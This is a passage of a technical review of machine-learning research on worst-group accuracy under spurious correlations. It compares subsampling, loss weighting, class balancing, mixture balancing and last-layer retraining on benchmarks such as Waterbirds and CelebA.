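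The condition is hard to satisfy. For unit Gaussians with 10,000 and 100 examples per group, r_p − r_m is about 1.39, so ‖ψ‖ can be at most 0.70. If ‖μ‖ = 4, the tilt then raises worst-group error from 0.003% to only 0.007%. In Chaudhuri and colleagues' illustrative family of Gaussians, the spurious weight never exceeds about 0.41 times the core weight, and it is below 0.12 times if p = m². The theorem thus covers weak spurious features, but the background in Waterbirds is a strong one. For strong, nearly noise-free spurious features, the memorization account of Sagawa and colleagues fits better.

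### Does the explanation hold with many features?

In one dimension, two examples determine the boundary, but with many features it can depend on a large part of the data. Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025), in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, simulated 10,000 examples with 4,000 features and a minority class of 15%. When they trained a maximum-margin classifier, more than half of the minority examples lay exactly on the margin, but the scores of minority test examples were spread across the boundary. The majority class had the same problem to a lesser degree. Lyu and colleagues also found this pattern when they fitted a linear classifier to gene-expression data, images and film reviews.

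The maximum-margin classifier therefore also performs poorly on rare classes in high dimensions, though not because of a few outliers. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) derives a lower bound on this classifier's worst-class error that approaches 1/2 as the imbalance grows. Lyu and colleagues analyse a remedy that keeps all the data and gives the minority class a larger margin.

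Chaudhuri and colleagues extended their theorems to many features, but under strong conditions. In their Gaussian corollary for imbalanced classes, the minority count is the logarithm of the majority count, so 10,000 majority examples correspond to about 9 minority ones.

### The tests on Waterbirds and CelebA

Because the theory fits low dimensions best, Chaudhuri and colleagues checked whether subsampling also helps there. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on each dataset and took the 2,048 features that enter its last layer. They then reduced these to the four principal components, the directions with the most variation, which accounted for about 99% of the variance. For the subsampled version, they kept the features fixed and fitted a new linear layer on group-balanced data. The table gives worst-group accuracy:

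| Dataset | Features | ERM | Balanced subsample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | all 2,048 | 63% | 88% |
| Waterbirds | top 4 components | 66% | 89% |
| CelebA | all 2,048 | 36% | 83% |
| CelebA | top 4 components | 40% | 83% |

Subsampling helped just as much with four components, so the gain does not depend on having thousands of features. In plots of each Waterbirds group, the examples did not look uniformly distributed along the strongest component.

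This is weak support for the role of tails. Almost any real feature would look different from a uniform distribution, and Chaudhuri and colleagues say only that the effect "might contribute" to the success of subsampling. They did not include loss weighting. If weighting had helped as much as subsampling, extreme examples could not have been the reason, because weights do not change which examples are extreme. Hill and colleagues later found no empirical support for a related explanation of last-layer retraining, based on the kind of solution that gradient descent tends to reach.

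### Can any algorithm do better?

Subsampling could beat ERM and still not be the best choice. *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification* (Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto, 2023; first released in 2022) compares subsampling with every possible algorithm.

They measure an algorithm by its excess risk, which is its expected test error minus the lowest error that any classifier could reach on the same distribution. The test data contain the majority and minority group in equal parts. No algorithm is best for every distribution, since one that always outputs the right answer for a particular distribution has zero excess risk there. They therefore look at each algorithm's worst case. The minimax excess risk is the smallest worst-case excess risk that any algorithm can achieve:

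$$\inf_{A}\ \sup_{P}\ \text{ExcessRisk}(A;P)$$

In the version with imbalanced classes, each input is a single number between 0 and 1. The only assumption about the classes is that their densities change gradually: between two points, a density can differ by at most the distance between them. Under this assumption,

$$\inf_{A}\ \sup_{P}\ \text{ExcessRisk}(A;P)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{600}\,n_{min}^{-1/3},$$

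where n_min is the number of minority examples. The number of majority examples does not appear. Even with infinitely many of them, the learner would know only the majority density. To classify an input, it must also know whether the minority density there is higher or lower, and only minority examples provide this information.

The bound is tiny, at 0.04 percentage points for 56 minority examples. It is useful because it shows how slowly the bound shrinks as the minority class grows, since the class must become eight times as large to halve the bound.

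A simple subsampling algorithm achieves this rate. It discards majority examples until both classes have n_min, divides the interval from 0 to 1 into K bins of equal width, and predicts the more common class in each bin. A density can vary by at most 1/K within a bin. The random error in estimating a density from n_min examples is about √(K/n_min), because a bin contains about n_min/K of them. The two kinds of error are equal when

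$$\frac1K=\sqrt{\frac{K}{n_{min}}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad K=n_{min}^{1/3},$$

and the total error is then proportional to n_min^(−1/3). With 1,000 minority examples, this means ten bins with about 100 examples of each class. Chatterji and colleagues prove that this algorithm's excess risk is at most a constant times n_min^(−1/3). Subsampling is therefore minimax optimal up to a constant factor.

The same calculation gives an idea of that factor. If the algorithm kept all n_maj majority examples and corrected for the class sizes, the random error in comparing the two densities would be about

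$$\sqrt{\frac{K}{n_{min}}+\frac{K}{n_{maj}}}.$$

Subsampling sets n_maj equal to n_min, which increases the random error by a factor of at most √2, however many examples it discards. Counting all examples and weighting them by class would achieve the same rate with a slightly smaller random error, so subsampling is not the only optimal method.

Other analyses also find that the number of minority examples is the limiting factor. *Sharp error bounds for imbalanced classification* (2023) proves upper bounds on excess risk that shrink like 1/(nπ), where π is the minority share and nπ is the expected number of minority examples. Xia and Klusowski's bound for random oversampling is the sum of two terms, one that shrinks as the whole dataset grows and one that shrinks only as the minority class grows.

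### When majority examples help the minority

With two groups instead of two classes, the result depends on how similar the groups are. Here Chatterji and colleagues assume that the same input has the same label probabilities in both groups, but that the groups contain different inputs. They define the overlap τ as one minus the total variation distance between the two input distributions. It is 0 if the groups have no inputs in common and 1 if their distributions are identical. The lower bound is now

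$$\frac{1}{200\,\bigl(n_{min}(2-\tau)+n_{maj}\,\tau\bigr)^{1/3}}.$$

For 100 minority and 10,000 majority examples, the expression in the outer parentheses is 200 at τ = 0, about 300 at τ = 0.01, and 1,190 at τ = 0.1. Majority examples start to matter when τ is around n_min/n_maj, here 1%. At full overlap, the expression is 10,100 and the bound is 3.7 times lower than without overlap. The proven upper bound for subsampling stays at n_min^(−1/3) regardless of overlap, so subsampling may be far from optimal when the overlap is large.

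Chatterji and colleagues consider a large overlap unlikely in real datasets, but the overlap depends on how one describes the inputs. In Waterbirds, the majority examples have matching backgrounds and the minority examples have mismatched ones, so as complete images they hardly overlap. If one describes only the bird, they are very similar, and landbirds make up 77% of each. A network whose features capture mainly the bird's shape could therefore learn about the minority groups from majority photographs.

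### The CIFAR-10 experiment

Chatterji and colleagues tested whether neural networks follow the predicted pattern by training convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They started with 2,500 cat images and 500 dog images, using 80% for training and the rest for validation. They then added only dogs, only cats, or both in a ratio of 5 cats to 1 dog. The test set contained 1,000 images of each animal.

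Adding dogs raised test accuracy by about 6 percentage points. Adding cats helped little or not at all, and sometimes reduced accuracy. Adding both was less than 2 points better than adding dogs alone. These networks used class weights and early stopping, with either cross-entropy or the loss Kini and colleagues designed for imbalanced data. The pattern was similar with group DRO.

The result fits the theory's claim about the value of minority examples, but none of these networks was trained on a subsample, so it does not show that discarding the extra cats would have been harmless. The experiment also used two classes and no spurious attribute. Subsampling was less accurate than the best method on some image tasks with imbalanced classes, according to results that Chatterji and colleagues compiled from earlier papers. It reached 53.1% on an imbalanced version of CIFAR-100, compared with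 59.5% for the best method, and 84.6% on an imbalanced CIFAR-10, compared with 87.8%.

### Beating subsampling by using structure

A minimax result concerns the hardest distribution that the assumptions allow. Chatterji and colleagues point out that an algorithm can do better on easier distributions if it uses something the groups have in common.

The earlier Gaussian example has such structure, since both classes have the same shape. A learner that knows this can estimate the two class averages and put the boundary halfway between them. With 10,000 and 100 examples, the standard deviation of this boundary is

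$$\tfrac12\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{10{,}000}+\tfrac{1}{100}}=0.05.$$

With a better classifier, the standard deviation of the boundary would be 0.07 on a balanced subsample and slightly lower on all the data. The maximum-margin boundary has a standard deviation of about 0.3 even after subsampling. Subsampling therefore improves the maximum-margin classifier here, but the better classifier does slightly better without it. If the centres were also known to be equally far from 0, the learner would not need any minority examples.

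Takahashi (2024), in *A replica analysis of under-bagging*, studied linear classifiers for a similar case with many features. The two classes have opposite centres and the same noise, so majority examples also contain information about the minority class. A classifier trained on a single balanced subsample barely improved as the majority class grew, because subsampling discards the extra examples. Under-bagging, which averages models trained on many balanced subsamples, kept improving. Loss weighting performed almost as well as under-bagging, but only with carefully tuned weights and regularization. With the default weights of common software packages, its performance fell rapidly as the majority class grew. The derivation uses the replica method from statistical physics, which is not fully rigorous.

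Combining subsampling with oversampling can also be better than subsampling alone. In *Restoring balance*, Loffredo, Pastore and colleagues (2024) calculated the performance of linear support vector machines (a family that includes the maximum-margin classifier) on high-dimensional data. The best results came from discarding some majority examples and adding some minority examples until the classes were equal in size.

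### With unlimited data, subsampling and loss weighting coincide

Subsampling and loss weighting have the same best model when each method minimizes its expected loss over the whole data distribution. Welfert, Stromberg and Sankar (2024) prove this for four groups in *Theoretical Guarantees of Data Augmented Last Layer Retraining Methods*. Loss weighting divides each group's loss by the group's share of the data, which cancels the shares in the expected loss and leaves the average of the four groups' expected losses. Subsampling minimizes the same average because it makes the four groups equally large. The result holds for any loss and any distribution, provided that a best model exists. Zhao and Thrampoulidis note the corresponding result for class weights, which are optimal for balanced accuracy when data is unlimited.

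Welfert and colleagues then assume Gaussian groups in order to calculate errors. Their setting is last-layer retraining on fixed features. Let D be the distance between the classes and C the distance between the attribute values within a class, both in standard deviations and in perpendicular directions. The classes are equally common, and each of the two minority groups has a share of π₀. For a squared loss, balancing by either method gives a worst-group error of

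$$\Phi(-D/2),$$

while ERM has a worst-group error of

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{-D^2+cC^2}{2\sqrt{D^2+c^2C^2}}\right),\qquad c=\frac{1-4\pi_0}{1+2\pi_0(1-2\pi_0)C^2}.$$

Suppose D = C = 4 and π₀ = 2.5%, so that 5% of each class has the unusual attribute, as in Waterbirds. Then c is 0.51, and the worst-group error is 19% for ERM and 2.3% for both balancing methods. ERM fails here without memorization or any effect of extreme examples. The groups overlap, so the linear model has to make some errors, and ERM gives the small groups a higher error rate because they contain few examples.

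Experiments with real features gave similar results for the two methods. Welfert and colleagues retrained the last layer on validation data with a strong penalty on large weights and measured worst-group error:

| Dataset | ERM | Subsampling | Loss weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 14.5% | 9.9 ± 0.8% | 10.0% |
| CelebA | 56.7% | 19.3 ± 3.1% | 21.7% |
| Coloured digits | 9.1% | 7.0 ± 0.4% | 5.4% |

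ERM does fairly well on Waterbirds because the validation set already splits each class evenly between the backgrounds. The standard deviations are over ten repetitions. Loss weighting has none because it uses the same data every time, whereas the result of subsampling depends on which examples are kept.

In this setting, subsampling does worse when data is limited, but the formulas of Stromberg and colleagues show how this disadvantage fades. In their Gaussian example, the worst-class error was 3.6 points higher with subsampling than with the best loss weight. With ten times as many examples, the formulas give 2.6% for subsampling and 2.5% for the best loss weight, and both approach 2.3% as the data grows.

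### Which assumptions separate the three results?

| | Chaudhuri and colleagues | Chatterji and colleagues | Welfert and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | finite, and a linear boundary separates the classes | finite, separable or not | unlimited for the equivalence |
| Classifier | maximum-margin | any | the one with the lowest expected loss |
| Compared with subsampling | ERM | every algorithm, each in its worst case | loss weighting |
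| Result for subsampling | better if the distribution has tails | optimal rate for imbalanced classes, or for groups with little overlap | the same best model |

Whether the data is separable explains the apparent conflict between Chaudhuri and colleagues and Welfert and colleagues. In the Gaussian example with centres at −4 and +4, suppose both classes grow at a fixed ratio of 100 to 1. At around 400,000 majority and 4,000 minority examples, the two samples begin to overlap. A maximum-margin classifier that fits all the data then no longer exists, and class weights start to affect where the boundary falls. With still more data, a weighted model would place it at 0, just as subsampling does. Chaudhuri and colleagues avoid this overlap by moving the class centres further apart as the sample grows, so the data stays separable.

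The minimax result is compatible with both. It covers all classifiers, including those that use weights, and ignores constant factors, so it cannot rank two methods whose errors shrink at the same rate.

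## Does balancing the classes help when nobody has labelled the groups?

Without labels for background or gender, a developer cannot use SUBG, RWG or group DRO, but can still balance the classes by subsampling (SUBY), balanced sampling (RWY) or loss weighting. This also changes the groups' shares of the data, because every group lies inside one class. Whether the worst group benefits depends largely on its class.

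### How class balancing changes the groups

With K classes, class balancing gives each class a share of 1/K and leaves the mix of groups within each class as it was. If group g has n_g examples and its class has n_y, the group's new share is

$$\frac{1}{K}\cdot\frac{n_g}{n_y}$$

Blond men are 5.7% of the blond people in CelebA, for example, so their share of the data rises from 0.9% to 2.9%. All three methods produce the same shares, if one counts draws or weights instead of examples for the two that keep all the data. The last column shows how many examples SUBY keeps on average:

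| Dataset | Group | Original share | Share after class balancing | Kept by SUBY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbirds on land | 73.0% | 47.5% | 1,057 |
| Waterbirds | landbirds on water | 3.8% | 2.5% | 56 |
| Waterbirds | waterbirds on water | 22.0% | 47.5% | 1,057 |
| Waterbirds | waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 2.5% | 56 |
| CelebA | non-blond women | 44.0% | 25.9% | 12,550 |
| CelebA | non-blond men | 41.1% | 24.1% | 11,717 |
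| CelebA | blond women | 14.1% | 47.1% | 22,880 |
| CelebA | blond men | 0.9% | 2.9% | 1,387 |
| CivilComments | not toxic, no identity | 55.1% | 31.1% | 18,958 |
| CivilComments | not toxic, identity | 33.6% | 18.9% | 11,557 |
| CivilComments | toxic, identity | 6.6% | 29.1% | 17,784 |
| CivilComments | toxic, no identity | 4.7% | 20.9% | 12,731 |

On CelebA, SUBY discards only people who are not blond, but on Waterbirds it removes more than two thirds of the landbirds on water. Landbirds' share of the birds on land falls only from 98.4% to 95%, and waterbirds' share of the birds on water rises from 85.2% to 95%. A model that uses only the background would still be right 95% of the time, as in the full training set.

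With two classes, one can write the effect on the ideal prediction as

$$\frac{P'(y=1\mid x)}{P'(y=0\mid x)}=\frac{n_0}{n_1}\cdot\frac{P(y=1\mid x)}{P(y=0\mid x)},$$

where P' refers to the balanced data, class 1 is the smaller class, and n_0 and n_1 are the class sizes. The odds of the smaller class rise by the same factor for every input. On CelebA the factor is 5.7, so the share of blond people rises from 2.0% to 10.6% among men and from 24.2% to 64.6% among women. The odds of being blond are 15.4 times as high for women as for men, both before and after. Class balancing therefore doesn't make gender less informative about hair colour. It makes a model readier to predict "blond" for everyone, which helps blond men because the usual mistake is to classify them as not blond.

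On Waterbirds, the same shift makes a model more likely to predict "waterbird". This raises accuracy for waterbirds on land but lowers it for landbirds on water, whose background already biases the model toward the wrong class.

LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, provide a simple test of this reasoning. They trained a ResNet-50 or BERT with and without class-balanced sampling, in three runs each and without early stopping. The table gives worst-group accuracy, along with the groups on which they found ERM weakest:

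| Dataset | Weakest groups under ERM | ERM | Class-balanced sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbirds on water, waterbirds on land | 72.4 ± 1.0% | 72.6 ± 3.2% |
| CelebA | blond men | 44.1 ± 0.9% | 66.3 ± 3.2% |
| CivilComments | toxic comments with an identity | 63.8 ± 6.2% | 60.2 ± 2.7% |
| MultiNLI | entailment and neutral pairs with negation | 67.4 ± 2.4% | 67.4 ± 2.4% |

Balancing the classes raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA by 22 points. It did not help on Waterbirds, as expected, because each class contains one weak group. MultiNLI's classes are already balanced. CivilComments should have benefited, because its weakest group is in the smaller class, but it did not. Training length seems to explain this, since the same paper shows that worst-group accuracy on CivilComments fell during training.

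### Accuracy collapses during long training

In *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024), LaBonte and colleagues investigated this decline by comparing all three ways of balancing classes. They used ConvNeXt-V2 Base, a convolutional network with 88 million parameters pretrained on ImageNet, for the image datasets and BERT Base for CivilComments. They trained each model with three random seeds and reported standard deviations. The seed also determined which examples SUBY kept. They left out MultiNLI because its classes are already balanced.

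They did not tune the learning rate, batch size or weight decay for each method, and they did not stop training early. They trained models for 100 epochs on Waterbirds and 20 on CelebA and CivilComments, which brought the training loss to around 0.0001 on Waterbirds and 0.001 on the other two. On CelebA this took about three times as many training steps as usual. They wanted to measure the full extent of overfitting, so the results describe training without early stopping.

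On CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy fell sharply during training with both balanced sampling and loss weighting. By the end, it was no better than with ERM, according to LaBonte and colleagues' conference poster. Subsampling avoided this drop. On Waterbirds, however, subsampling did worst, and balanced sampling and loss weighting maintained their accuracy. Swin Transformers and ResNets gave similar results on the image datasets.

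The collapse is a problem for JTT, which relies on the mistakes of a briefly trained model. If worst-group accuracy falls during training, the early model may be better than the later one. LaBonte and colleagues conclude that methods like JTT may be justified only with a suitable form of class balancing.

### Is overfitting to the rare group the cause?

LaBonte and colleagues believe that the model overfits the minority group within the smaller class. With balanced sampling on CelebA, each blond person appears about 67 times in 20 epochs and each non-blond person about 12 times. On CivilComments, each toxic comment appears about 88 times and each non-toxic comment about 11 times. With loss weighting, every example appears equally often, but those in the smaller class get 5.7 times the weight on CelebA and 7.8 times on CivilComments.

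Several observations support this. The collapse occurred on the two datasets with the largest class imbalance and not on Waterbirds, where the factor is 3.3. Subsampling, which gives all remaining examples the same weight, avoided it. Training time also matters: in the shorter CelebA runs of 2023, balanced sampling still had its 22-point advantage over ERM, which disappeared in the longer runs of 2024. (The main networks differed, but a ResNet also collapsed in the longer runs.)

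These results don't show that repetition itself causes the harm. Each blond woman is repeated as often as each blond man, and comparing balancing methods gives only indirect evidence about what a model memorizes. Another possible explanation is that the effect of example weights fades in overparameterized models. This should leave a reweighted model close to an ERM model, which is roughly where these models ended up. The two explanations are compatible, since a model can still have memorized the blond men when the example weights no longer matter.

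Hill and colleagues found the same collapse when they balanced groups instead of classes. Group-balanced sampling and group-based loss weighting lost much of their worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments, while SUBG did not. On MultiNLI, only loss weighting collapsed. Hill and colleagues suggest it put too much weight on noisy minority examples. But balanced sampling minimizes the same expected loss, so noise alone can't explain why it didn't collapse too. The way training reaches a solution must also matter, perhaps because a few heavily weighted examples disrupt training more than many ordinary ones.

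### Why class subsampling fails on Waterbirds

LaBonte and colleagues attribute subsampling's poor result on Waterbirds to landbirds on water, the small minority group in the larger class. They write that subsampling reduces this group's proportion, which falls from 3.8% to 2.5%. But balanced sampling also reduces the proportion, and it worked well, so the proportion can't explain the difference between the two methods.

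The number of different images is a better explanation. SUBY keeps about 56 landbirds on water, while balanced sampling can use all 184. SUBG also keeps only 56 and does well on Waterbirds, but it keeps just 56 landbirds on land, whereas SUBY keeps 1,057. Within each class, SUBY therefore combines the strong imbalance of the full dataset with minority groups as small as SUBG's. This fits the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues, in which SUBY scored below both RWY and SUBG on Waterbirds.

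CelebA's larger class contains no small minority group. It is split almost evenly between women and men, and SUBY still keeps more than 11,000 of each. Developers without group labels cannot check for such a group directly, so they need some knowledge of how the data arose to follow the advice to avoid SUBY when there is one.

### A mixture of subsampling and balanced sampling

To limit both problems, LaBonte and colleagues propose a method between the two, which they call mixture balancing:

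1. Choose a class ratio r that is smaller than the one in the dataset, such as 2:1.
2. Before training, discard random examples from the larger class until it is r times the size of the smaller one.
3. Train on this subset with balanced sampling, so that both classes appear equally often in the batches on average.

A ratio of 1:1 is the same as SUBY, and the original ratio is the same as RWY. With a ratio in between, the model trains on more of the larger class than with SUBY and repeats the smaller class less than with RWY. At 2:1 on Waterbirds, the model trains on 2,226 landbirds, including about 111 on water, and each waterbird appears twice as often as each landbird. At 3:1 on CivilComments, it trains on 122,060 comments, or 45% of the data, and each toxic comment appears three times as often as each non-toxic one.

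Mixture balancing had the highest worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (81.1% with a 2:1 ratio) and CivilComments (77.6% with 3:1). Its advantage on Waterbirds is small, since balanced sampling alone reached 79.9%, and each figure is an average of only three runs. On CelebA, plain subsampling was best at 74.1%, although the mixture reduced the collapse considerably.

Both steps seem to be necessary. LaBonte and colleagues also tried keeping all the data and drawing the classes in a ratio such as 2:1. This only partly corrects the class imbalance in the batches, and it did worse.

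Training several models on different balanced subsets, as in Takahashi's under-bagging, would also use more of the larger class's examples. However, one can't simply average the parameters of several neural networks as one can with linear models. Training each network separately also takes a lot of compute, whereas mixture balancing needs only one model.

### Choosing the ratio without group labels

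LaBonte and colleagues used validation group labels to find these ratios, which a developer without group labels could not do, so they repeated the selection with two criteria that don't need those labels. Selecting by worst-class accuracy gave the same settings as the group labels on all three datasets. Selecting by a "bias-unsupervised" validation score gave the same settings on CelebA and CivilComments, but on Waterbirds it led to balanced sampling, which scored 1.2 points lower.

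This is encouraging, but the choice was easy because it involved only a few balancing methods and ratios, with fixed hyperparameters and no choice of when to stop training. Idrissi and colleagues chose among 50 combinations of hyperparameters and every epoch, so there were far more opportunities for a poor criterion to result in a bad model. On Waterbirds, the evenly split validation set also makes class-based criteria more reliable.

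### Does this overturn the advice against class subsampling?

Idrissi and colleagues advised against SUBY because it scored below RWY on all four datasets, but LaBonte and colleagues found that SUBY was the best way to balance the classes on CelebA. Architecture probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because Hill and colleagues used a ResNet-50, as Idrissi and colleagues had, and also found that subsampling was the best form of class balancing for ordinary training on CelebA. Loss weighting did very poorly in their comparison.

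Early stopping explains part of the disagreement. Idrissi and colleagues picked the best epoch for each method, so they measured RWY near its peak. Their best RWY models had trained for about 19 of 60 epochs on CelebA and about four epochs on CivilComments, where LaBonte and colleagues trained for 20. The 2023 paper by LaBonte and colleagues cites a score of 78.9% from earlier work for early-stopped RWY on CivilComments. Their own run without early stopping scored 60.2%. With a good stopping point, balanced sampling seems to do about as well as the mixture.

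But early stopping can't be the whole explanation, because RWY still beat SUBY on average when Idrissi and colleagues trained without it. In those runs they could choose the learning rate and batch size by worst-group accuracy, though, whereas LaBonte and colleagues used one standard setting throughout. Idrissi and colleagues also trained their text models for at most seven epochs, which may be too few for a full collapse.

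Group structure explains why SUBY did badly on Waterbirds in both studies, but not why it scored very low on CivilComments in the earlier one. CivilComments scores are hard to compare between the papers. Idrissi and colleagues report 67.5% for early-stopped RWY, 11 points below the figure in the 2023 paper, so tuning or evaluation must have differed.

Class subsampling is a reasonable choice when the rare group is in the smaller class and nobody can tune the stopping point. However, Hill and colleagues found that it consistently lowered average accuracy during training, which they attribute to the lack of data. RWY uses more of the data and probably does at least as well if the stopping point is well chosen.

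### Do larger models make the problem worse?

In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues found that larger models had higher worst-group error on CelebA and Waterbirds. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) tested ordinary ERM instead. The study varied the depth and width of ResNet, VGG and BERT models, some pretrained and some trained from scratch, and trained them until they fitted nearly all the training data. Larger models did not do worse on the worst group in any setting. Pretrained models improved with size on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, but not on CelebA. On Waterbirds, a ResNet-152 had about 18% less worst-group error than a ResNet-18. Models trained from scratch did not improve with size.

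LaBonte and colleagues added class balancing. They fine-tuned pretrained models in six sizes of ConvNeXt-V2 and five sizes of BERT. They give the range as 3.4 to 101 million parameters, although their own list of models puts the largest BERT at 109 million. With a suitable balancing method, larger models generally had higher worst-group accuracy. The gain was up to 12 points for models that fitted all their training data and up to 40 points for models that did not. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable method, worst-group accuracy stayed level or fell as models grew, most severely on CivilComments. Average training accuracy rose with size in every case, so it did not show that worst-group accuracy was failing to improve.

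*Group Robustness Under the Microscope* (Zhang, 2025), a master's thesis by one of the co-authors, reports that with mixture balancing, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 69.2% for the smallest ConvNeXt-V2 to 81.1% for the largest. On CivilComments, going from a small BERT to BERT Base added up to 12 points. Without class balancing, scaling could lower worst-group accuracy by more than 10%.

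The trend depended on whether a model could fit all its training data, but this relationship varied across datasets. ConvNeXt-V2 kept improving on Waterbirds and CelebA well after it had reached 100% training accuracy. On CivilComments, accuracy declined slightly beyond that point. BERT never fitted all of MultiNLI at any size, but it improved greatly as it grew. Since MultiNLI needs no class balancing, this improvement is evidence that larger models help, but not that class balancing does.

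LaBonte and colleagues also repeated the ResNet experiments of Pham and colleagues, this time with class balancing. On Waterbirds, larger models helped much more than they had without balancing, whether training covered the whole network or only its last layer. On CelebA, balancing raised accuracy at every size, but larger ResNets still had no clear advantage over smaller ones, whereas larger ConvNeXt-V2 models did. The benefit of a larger model therefore depends on its architecture as well as on balancing.

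These results narrow the earlier finding more than they contradict it. LaBonte and colleagues describe the 2020 result as coming from ERM with imbalanced classes, but Sagawa and colleagues found it with group-based loss weights. Sagawa and colleagues' ERM models did badly at every size. Combining a large model with reweighting and long training harmed the rare groups, and the same combination led to the collapse on CivilComments. With subsampling, larger models did better in 2020 too.

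Pretraining is the other main difference. The Waterbirds models of 2020 all used the same fixed features, whatever their size. A larger pretrained ConvNeXt-V2 has more capacity to memorize but probably also better features for recognizing birds, so the experiment changes both. LaBonte and colleagues suggest that on Waterbirds and CelebA, the core features may be informative enough, relative to the spurious ones, that extra capacity does no harm. They leave open why CivilComments behaves differently.

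### What class balancing leaves unequal

Class balancing cannot correct the imbalance within a class, and on their poster LaBonte and colleagues acknowledge that it improves worst-group accuracy less than more targeted methods. They looked for a trace of the remaining inequality in the features that enter a network's last layer. For each group they calculated the covariance matrix of these features and its largest eigenvalue λ₁, which measures how widely the group is spread along its most variable direction. They then compared the minority and majority group within each class y:

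$$\rho(y)=\frac{\lambda_1(\text{minority group})}{\lambda_1(\text{majority group})}$$

In models trained with the best class-balancing method for each dataset, this ratio was at least 1 for every class, except in one run on CelebA. So minority groups were more spread out than majority groups of the same class, which could make them harder to separate from the other class. This pattern did not hold between groups of different classes, and the group with the largest eigenvalue did not always have the lowest accuracy.

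LaBonte and colleagues also checked whether the class with the largest ratio had the largest accuracy gap between its groups. The two matched in 9 of 12 runs, including all six on CelebA and CivilComments. Guessing would give 5.5 matches on average, and the three runs on each dataset are not independent, so this is weak evidence that the spread causes the errors. Sample size may also contribute to the pattern. In many dimensions, the largest eigenvalue estimated from a small sample tends to be too large, and the minority group has fewer training examples by definition.

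## Do the gains come from better features or from a rebalanced last layer?

A neural network that classifies images has two parts. Most of its layers turn an input x into a list of numbers z(x), its features, and the last layer combines these into a score for each class. With two classes, a single score is enough:

$$f(x)=w\cdot z(x)+b$$

Balancing could raise worst-group accuracy by changing either the features or the last-layer weights w. It might teach the network to recognize the bird's shape. Or ordinary training (ERM) may already produce features for both shape and background but give the background too much weight in w, which balancing could correct.

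Suppose one feature is 1 for a waterbird's shape and −1 for a landbird's, and another is 1 for a water background and −1 for land. If the last layer gives them weights of 1 and 2, a waterbird on land gets a score of 1 − 2 = −1, and the model calls it a landbird. With weights of 2 and 1, the same features give a score of 2 − 1 = 1, and the prediction is correct. When changing these weights is enough, the whole network doesn't need retraining, and a new last layer takes little time and few labelled examples to train.

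### Does ordinary training learn the core feature?

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this by removing the backgrounds. They trained a pretrained ResNet-50 with ERM on several versions of Waterbirds, then tested it on birds with their backgrounds and on the same birds in front of plain grey. The table gives worst-group accuracy:

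| Training images | Test birds with backgrounds | Test birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of birds on their usual background | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% on their usual background | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% on their usual background | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| all birds on grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network trained without any images of birds on the wrong background correctly classified 94% of the birds in the worse class when the background was removed. Its score for a complete image was also close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, as in the example with two features.

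However, these networks had been pretrained on ImageNet. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained small networks from scratch on pairs of pictures. The top picture was a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom picture, which was harder to classify, determined the label. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of training pairs, a new linear classifier could identify the bottom picture's class from the network's features almost as well as if there had been no digit.

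When the upper digit predicted the label perfectly, the network's worst-group accuracy was 0%. A new linear classifier trained on the network's features still reached 99% if the lower picture was also a digit. If the lower picture was a car or a truck, the features were no more useful than those of a network trained only on the upper digits, which gave 61.4%. ERM can therefore fail to learn a core feature when a much simpler feature predicts the label perfectly.

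### Deep feature reweighting

Kirichenko and colleagues turned this finding into a method called deep feature reweighting (DFR):

1. Train a network with ERM on the whole training set, without balancing.
2. Remove its last layer, and use the remaining layers to compute features for a held-out set of examples with group labels. Rescale each feature to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
3. Balance the held-out set by group subsampling (SUBG).
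4. Fit a logistic regression to these features. Add an ℓ1 penalty, a multiple of the sum of the absolute weights, which sets many weights to zero.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with new random draws, and average the weights.

DFR therefore applies SUBG only to the last layer. The smallest group in the Waterbirds validation set has 133 images, so cutting all four groups to that size leaves 532 images for 2,048 features. The penalty matters with so little data, and removing it lowered worst-group accuracy from 92.9% to 87.7%. On CelebA, averaging three fits instead of using one raised worst-group accuracy from 85% to 88.6%. This averaging is the same idea as under-bagging, which Takahashi analysed for linear classifiers.

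The following results are worst-group accuracies in percent. Kirichenko and colleagues took the scores for SUBG and group DRO from earlier papers.

| Method | Group labels used to fit the model | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| SUBG | training set | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | not given |
| Group DRO | training set | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |
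| DFR on validation data | validation set | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
| DFR on training data | training set | 90.2 | 80.7 | 71.5 | 58.0 |
| DFR on training data, no minority groups in step 1 | training set | 89.9 | 89.0 | 73.0 | 66.5 |

DFR on validation data roughly matched group DRO on three datasets and was 3 points behind on MultiNLI. DFR had an advantage on Waterbirds because the validation set contains more than twice as many waterbirds on land as the training set. The CivilComments scores for ERM and DFR come from the version with eight separate identity attributes.

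The last row is a closer comparison with SUBG. The network learned its features without any minority examples, and its worst-group accuracy was 31.9% on Waterbirds and 21.7% on CelebA. Kirichenko and colleagues then fitted only the last layer to balanced subsets of the training data, each as small as the one SUBG uses. This did at least as well as SUBG, which trains the whole network on such a subset. On these two datasets, the network therefore does not need balanced data to learn useful features.

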